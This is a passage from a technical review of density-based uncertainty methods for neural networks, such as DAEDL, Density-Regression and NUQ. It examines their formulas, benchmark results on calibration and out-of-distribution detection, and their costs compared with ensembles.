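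A reconstruction loss can help without preventing collapse, perhaps because it applies only to training images and penalises discarding a detail according to how much that detail varies among them. If the points in the two side-by-side clusters have a vertical standard deviation of 0.3, a network that discards the vertical coordinate can still reconstruct every point at the average height, with a mean squared error of only 0.09 in that coordinate. A new point 5 units above the clusters then gets the same features as a training point. In the experiment by Charpentier and colleagues, networks with a reconstruction loss did collapse the two dimensions into one.

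If every training digit is white, a decoder can reconstruct them all in white without any colour information, so the network doesn't need to encode colour. The slant and position of strokes vary between training digits, so the network must encode them to reconstruct each digit. Rotating a digit also changes its strokes' slant and position, which may be why MIR did so well on rotated digits.

Mean squared error also gives little weight to fine details in photographs. These details often cover few pixels or change their values only slightly, so a decoder can omit them without increasing the error much. When Charpentier and colleagues reconstructed CIFAR images from a trained network, the results lacked much of the originals' detail. If the features don't contain that detail, a density model can't detect its loss in a blurred photograph.

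The two groups also attached the decoder at different points. MIR reconstructs the image from the same hidden features to which it fits its density model. Charpentier and colleagues attached their decoder to the last residual block, before the pooling layer averages each feature over the whole image. Their decoder could therefore use information about an image's layout that pooling removes from the features NatPN uses for its density. This may have weakened the effect of reconstruction in their image tests, but it doesn't explain the collapse on the artificial clusters, where the network had no pooling layer.

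## Attempts to make density-based uncertainty calibrated

DDU outputs a density and class probabilities separately. Most attempts to fix density scores combine the two, either by lowering the network's confidence where the density is low or by estimating density and class ambiguity together. Others keep the score as it is and try to improve the features or the density model.

### Scaling the logits by density

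*Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024) builds on evidential deep learning (EDL). An EDL network outputs an amount of evidence e_c for each class c, and these amounts define a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + e_c. The average probability of a class is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. For example, suppose a network with ten classes outputs 10 units of evidence for "cat" and none for the rest. The parameter is 11 for "cat" and 1 for each of the other nine classes, so "cat" gets a probability of only 11/20, or 55%.

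Their own method, DAEDL, drops the added 1 and multiplies the logits by a normalised density s(x):

α_c = exp(s(x) · logit_c).

To get s(x), they fit the same Gaussians as DDU to the training features and rescale the log-density:

s(x) = (log q(z) − d_min) / (d_max − d_min), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

d_min and d_max are the lowest and highest log-densities among the training images. The class probabilities are then softmax(s(x) · logits), which is temperature scaling with a temperature of 1/s(x) for each image. With logits of 4 and 0, the first class's probability drops from 98% when s is 1 to 60% when s is 0.1. When s is 0, the scaled logits are all zero, so every class gets the same probability.

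Density-Softmax, an earlier method, does much the same. According to Yoon and Kim, its uncertainty has the same form as theirs, and the two methods differ only in how they obtain the normalised density. NatPN also lets density change the prediction, but does so by scaling the evidence. Its parameter for class c is 1 + n · q(z) · p(c), where n is a constant and p(c) is the class probability before adjusting for density. With two classes and p(c) = 90%, the final probability of c is 89% when n · q(z) is 100 and 63% when it is 1.

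### What scaling does to the ranking of errors

Scaling the logits by density can reduce a network's overconfidence on shifted images without making its confidence any better at separating errors from correct predictions. If the logits of every image taken at dusk were multiplied by 0.5, the network would be less confident about all of them, but with two classes their ranking by confidence would stay the same. The ranking can change only if the images have different densities.

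This can help or hurt. Suppose the training images for the invented network that tells cats from dogs have log-densities between −12 and −2.5, about the range that 10,000 images would give.

| Features | True chance of error | s(x) | Confidence after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the centre of the cats | 0.03% | 1 | 99.97% |
| (0.5, 0), near the boundary | 12% | 0.89 | 86% |
| (2, 4), to one side of the cats | 0.03% | 0.16 | 78% |
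| (0, 0), halfway between the classes | 50% | 0.86 | 50% |

Scaling the logits avoids the worst mistake of a pure density score. The two logits are equal at (0, 0), so multiplying them by any number leaves the prediction at 50%, and the point correctly ranks as the least certain. But (2, 4) now ranks as less certain than (0.5, 0), even though an error is more than 300 times as likely at (0.5, 0). The unscaled softmax probabilities ranked these two points correctly. Scaling would be an improvement only if the rule for telling cats from dogs stopped working around (2, 4).

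The lower limit on s(x) also causes a problem, because every image with a lower density than all the training images gets an s of 0. These images all have the same uncertainty, and their predicted class has to come from the unscaled logits. In the example, the shift to warmer light would give about 40% of the images an s of 0 without making the classifier less accurate.

d_min also depends on a single training image, the most unusual one. One damaged photograph in the training set could lower d_min so far that s(x) would stay close to 1 for most shifted images, and scaling would have almost no effect.

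### Tests of density-aware evidential learning

Yoon and Kim tested how well uncertainty estimates separate a VGG-16 network's correct predictions from its errors on clean CIFAR-10 images. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), with correct predictions as the positive class. DAEDL scored 99.08%, compared with 98.72% for I-EDL, the best of the earlier evidential methods they tested. Some of this small lead comes from DAEDL's better classifier, because a random ranking would score about the same as the classifier's accuracy, which was 91.11% for DAEDL and 89.20% for I-EDL. DAEDL achieved 90% of the possible improvement over a random ranking, and I-EDL achieved 88%.

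DAEDL's Brier score was 0.143, much better than I-EDL's 0.352 and PostNet's 0.228. Density may have contributed little to this improvement. In the example with 10 units of evidence, a correct prediction at 55% has a Brier score of 0.225, so dropping the added 1 could by itself account for a large improvement. Without the density, DAEDL's average probabilities have the same form as those of an ordinary softmax network, but the comparison on clean images doesn't include a softmax network trained without dropout.

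The tests on CIFAR-10-C measured only how well DAEDL distinguished corrupted images from clean ones. Its AUPR was 57.9% at the mildest corruption and 77.7% at the strongest, compared with 56.4% and 75.0% for the highest softmax probability of an ordinary network. These modest gains don't show whether DAEDL is better at ranking the classifier's errors on corrupted images. To find out, a researcher could rank one network's predictions on those images twice, once with s(x) and once with s fixed at 1.

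Combining the two signals seems to add little to density alone when detecting images from other datasets. DAEDL detected SVHN with an AUROC of 89.2%, while Mukhoti and colleagues had reached 89.6% with DDU's density and the same type of network. This comparison is only rough because the training differed, but Yoon and Kim didn't include DDU or an ensemble among their baselines. Their experiments on handwritten digits isolate the effect of density. Adding it to their version of EDL raised the AUPR for detecting Japanese characters from 98.86% to 99.74%, whereas adding only spectral normalisation made no difference.

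The proof that DAEDL is distance-aware assumes that s(x) always falls as the average distance to the training features rises, which isn't true when the features form clusters. The proof's extension to distances between inputs requires residual connections, which VGG-16 doesn't have.

### Widening the error bars in regression

Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Regression*, carried the idea behind Density-Softmax over to networks that predict a number, such as a temperature or the distance to an object. The network predicts a mean and a variance. The density p(z) leaves the mean unchanged but enters the variance:

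σ²(x) = 1 / (2 · p(z) · exp(r(z))),

where r(z) is a learned linear function of the hidden features. If the density falls to a quarter, the variance quadruples and the error bars become twice as wide.

The developer first trains the whole network without the density, then freezes the features and fits a normalising flow to them, and finally retrains the output layer with the density included. The last step lets the output layer adapt to the densities of the training data, but not to densities outside that range, where the formula is very sensitive to changes in density. A drop of 10 in the log-density makes the error bars about 150 times wider if r(z) stays the same.

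Bui and Liu measured calibration by comparing each confidence level with the share of true values below the corresponding predicted limit. For example, 90% of the true temperatures should be below the network's 90% limit. The calibration error is the sum, over several confidence levels, of the squared differences between the confidence level and the share.

In one test, networks trained to forecast temperature on one weather station's data from 2009 to 2016 made forecasts for another station in 2022. Density-Regression had a calibration error of 0.23, compared with 0.25 for an ensemble and 0.58 for a single network. The results varied by 0.10 or more between runs, so the small lead over the ensemble is weak evidence that Density-Regression is better calibrated. It came seventh of the nine methods, behind the ensemble, SNGP and DUE, on negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a forecast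 gives the true value a higher probability density. In another test, where the networks were trained on red wines and predicted the quality of white ones, Density-Regression and the ensemble scored almost the same (0.43 and 0.44).

The hardest test was estimating the distance to every pixel in a photograph. The networks trained on indoor scenes and were then tested on indoor scenes with noise designed to mislead them or outdoor scenes taken from a car. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error), followed by the typical error the network predicted.

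| Method | Indoor | Indoor with noise | Outdoor | Calibration error, outdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.038 / 0.035 | 0.062 / 0.036 | 0.358 / 0.086 | 27.3 |
| NatPN | 0.038 / 0.040 | 0.102 / 0.051 | 0.401 / 0.136 | 26.5 |
| Ensemble | 0.030 / 0.042 | 0.059 / 0.043 | 0.344 / 0.132 | 22.6 |
| Density-Regression | 0.036 / 0.038 | 0.060 / 0.045 | 0.360 / 0.136 | 20.7 |

Density-Regression had the lowest calibration error outdoors, but it was still badly calibrated. Its errors were more than 2.5 times as large as it predicted, and its calibration error was about 250 times the indoor value of 0.081. Density can't explain all of the increase in predicted error, because the single network also predicted larger errors outdoors. NatPN, which also uses density, was barely better calibrated than the single network.

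These measurements don't show whether the error bars are widest where the errors are largest. A network that gave every outdoor pixel the same, suitably wide error bars could be well calibrated on average. Bui and Liu show pictures in which Density-Regression assigns more uncertainty to the pixels it gets wrong, but their main results don't include a measure of how well its uncertainty ranks pixels by error.

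### Estimating density and class ambiguity together

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* introduces NUQ, which uses the features or logits of a trained network to estimate class probabilities from nearby training points, giving closer points more weight. If a new image has three neighbours, two cats with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and a dog with a weight of 0.1, the estimated probability of "cat" is 90%.

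Such an estimate is less reliable where there are few training points or where the classes mix. Let η be the true probability of one of two classes at a point z. With many training points, the variance of the estimate is approximately

τ² = C · η(1 − η) / (N · p(z)),

where N is the number of training points, p(z) is their density and C depends on how the weights fall with distance. NUQ's total uncertainty is

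U = min(η, 1 − η) + 2√(2/π) · τ.

NUQ uses the first term, the error rate of the best possible classifier, as the aleatoric part. It uses the second, an upper bound on the average additional risk from estimating η, as the epistemic part. In practice, NUQ replaces η and p(z) with estimates.

In the cat-and-dog example, the density is about 800 times lower at (2, 4) than at (0, 0), but η(1 − η) is also about 750 times smaller. The epistemic parts are therefore almost equal, and the first term, which is 0.0003 at (2, 4) and 0.5 at (0, 0), puts the two points in the right order.

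The formula also has a weakness. If all the neighbours of an image have the same label, the estimate of η(1 − η) is zero, so the epistemic part is also zero, however far away the neighbours are.

The derivation assumes that the distribution shift leaves the class probabilities at each point unchanged. This may not hold for the features that NUQ uses, even if it holds for the images. If a network maps a dusk sky to the features of a building, the neighbours will all be buildings and the density may be high, so NUQ will assign low uncertainty to the wrong label. The bound also applies to the classifier made from the neighbours, not to the network. The two predicted the same label for 97.5% of CIFAR-100 images, but they could differ more often on shifted ones.

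NUQ's ImageNet results are for OOD detection. On ImageNet-O, it reached an AUROC of 82.4%, compared with 74.1% for DDU and 51.9% for an ensemble of five. Its lead over DDU was larger on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of objects from ImageNet's classes. NUQ reached 99.5% there and the ensemble 84.4%, while the paper reports 80.1% for DDU in one table and 74.2% in another.

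The images in ImageNet-R belong to classes the network was trained on, so it can still classify them correctly. An AUROC of 99.5% means that NUQ assigns higher uncertainty to almost any drawing than to almost any photograph, so it ranks errors poorly on a mixture of the two. NUQ might still rank errors well among the drawings alone, which researchers could check because the images have labels.

The choice of density model mattered. On ImageNet, NUQ used a kernel estimate, which adds up the weights of nearby training points and can follow classes of any shape. On CIFAR-100, DDU's Gaussians worked better (89.7% for detecting SVHN, compared with 84% to 87% for kernel estimates), and NUQ and DDU performed about equally. The comparison used to choose the density model included the same out-of-distribution images as the main test, so the reported result may be slightly optimistic.

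One experiment tested how well uncertainty scores rank errors on shifted images. A small network trained on MNIST classified 10,000 digits rotated by 30 to 45 degrees, and the researchers plotted its accuracy as they added digits in order of increasing uncertainty. The epistemic part of NUQ alone ranked the errors clearly better than DDU and about as well as an ensemble. This supports including class ambiguity in the score, but rotated digits are a much simpler problem than corrupted photographs or street scenes.

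Some evidence also comes from unshifted text, where a language model could skip classifying the sentences it was least certain about. With only 1% of the training data available, DDU did much worse on one dataset than the model's highest class probability, while NUQ did at least as well as that probability. The paper attributes DDU's result to its assumption that each class has Gaussian features.

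### Better features and density models

Charpentier and colleagues tried to improve training by pretraining a ResNet-50 in different ways, then training it on CIFAR-100 with either NatPN's density model or DUE's Gaussian process.

| Method and pretraining data | Accuracy | Brier score | OOD detection, epistemic score (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatPN, none | 78.5% | 0.302 | 0.858 |
| NatPN, CIFAR-100 | 76.3% | 0.343 | 0.769 |
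| NatPN, ImageNet | 84.2% | 0.237 | 0.891 |
| DUE, CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 0.369 | not applicable |
| DUE, ImageNet | 82.4% | 0.281 | not applicable |

Pretraining on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 lowered NatPN's Brier score by 31%, from 0.343. But the network also made 33% fewer errors, which could explain the whole improvement. The same is true of DUE, whose Brier score fell by 24% and errors by 26%. Pretraining on ImageNet therefore gave a better classifier, but these figures don't show that it made the probabilities more trustworthy at a given accuracy. For NatPN, pretraining on CIFAR-100 was also worse than no pretraining, so the 31% drop overstates the gain from pretraining on ImageNet instead of training from scratch.

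When Charpentier and colleagues replaced NatPN's simple normalising flow with a more flexible one, its Brier score on CIFAR-100 improved from 0.523 to 0.434, although its accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. The AUROC for OOD detection with the epistemic score rose from 0.510, practically chance, to 0.729. Density affects NatPN's class probabilities, so a bad fit can harm them as well as OOD detection.

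They also found that it helped to train the features and the uncertainty model together, with a different learning rate for each. The paper gives a pair of rates for each of two methods, but the pairs are swapped between its table and its text, so developers should be careful about copying them.

Normalising the features helped NatPN but not DUE. Batch normalisation after the network's last layer keeps the features within a limited region, which makes it easier to fit a density in many dimensions. Changing the prior, which determines the prediction when there is no evidence, had little effect, although Yoon and Kim had suggested that a badly chosen prior was an important reason for the poor accuracy of evidential methods.

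None of these experiments tested how well density ranks errors on shifted data. The pretraining results come from clean CIFAR-100 images, and the experiments on feature normalisation measured accuracy, the Brier score and OOD detection.

A more recent proposal aims to make the features preserve distances better. Venkataramanan and Denzler (2025), in *Distance-informed Neural Processes*, add a penalty to the training loss when the largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix is too high or the smallest is too low:

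Σ [max(0, λ₁ − σ_min)² + max(0, σ_max − λ₂)²], with the sum running over all layers.

Unlike spectral normalisation, this penalty discourages a layer from shrinking distances even without residual connections. But a layer with fewer outputs than inputs loses information even if all its singular values are 1.

Venkataramanan and Denzler's method then compares a new input with known examples and gives each example a weight that falls with its distance from the input. The weights in their formula always add up to one, so they can't all approach zero when the input is far from the examples. This contradicts their explanation that the prediction should then be uncertain because all the weights approach zero. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee uncertainty for such inputs, though the network may still be uncertain about them for other reasons. They do report better calibration in regression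 and classification.

### Recalibrating with labelled data

DAEDL's temperature of 1/s(x) doesn't depend on how often the network is wrong at a given density. A developer could instead learn that relationship from labelled images, for example by setting

T(x) = a + b · (d_max − log q(z))

and choosing a and b to minimise the average of −log p(correct class). If density revealed nothing about errors on those images, b would come out close to zero and the result would be ordinary temperature scaling. Density would then do little harm on familiar data.

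However, the fit can't determine how quickly errors increase at densities that don't occur in the labelled images. In the cat-and-dog example, the softmax probabilities are already correct on familiar images, so the best values are a = 1 and b = 0. With these values, the network would be about 87% confident on average in fog, where only half of its predictions are correct.

Adding foggy images to the calibration data would help only slightly, because their average density is almost the same as that of familiar images. A density-based correction that lowered the network's confidence on foggy images would also lower it on familiar ones. Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar conflict between calibration under shift and calibration on familiar images.

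### Cost compared with a small ensemble

All these methods need only one network. On ImageNet, training the network took 49 hours and fitting NUQ took another 28 minutes. The network took 225 seconds to process the test images, and computing NUQ's uncertainties added 21 seconds. An ensemble of five would take about 245 hours to train and almost 19 minutes to process the same images. Bui and Liu report that their ensemble took up about four times as much storage as Density-Regression and was about five times slower. DAEDL needs little more than the Gaussians that DDU already uses.

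However, NUQ can use much more memory because its kernel estimates require the training points themselves. At four bytes per number, storing 1,000 logits for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 5 gigabytes, while five ResNet-50s with about 25.5 million weights each take about half a gigabyte.

An ensemble can also contain fewer than five networks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* tested ensembles of different sizes on OOD detection. With networks trained on CIFAR-100, an ensemble of two detected SVHN with an AUROC of 82.3%, and an ensemble of five with 82.9%. For ImageNet-O, the figures were 49.8% and 51.9%. If two networks were also enough for ranking errors under shift, the saving from a density method would be closer to a factor of two than five.
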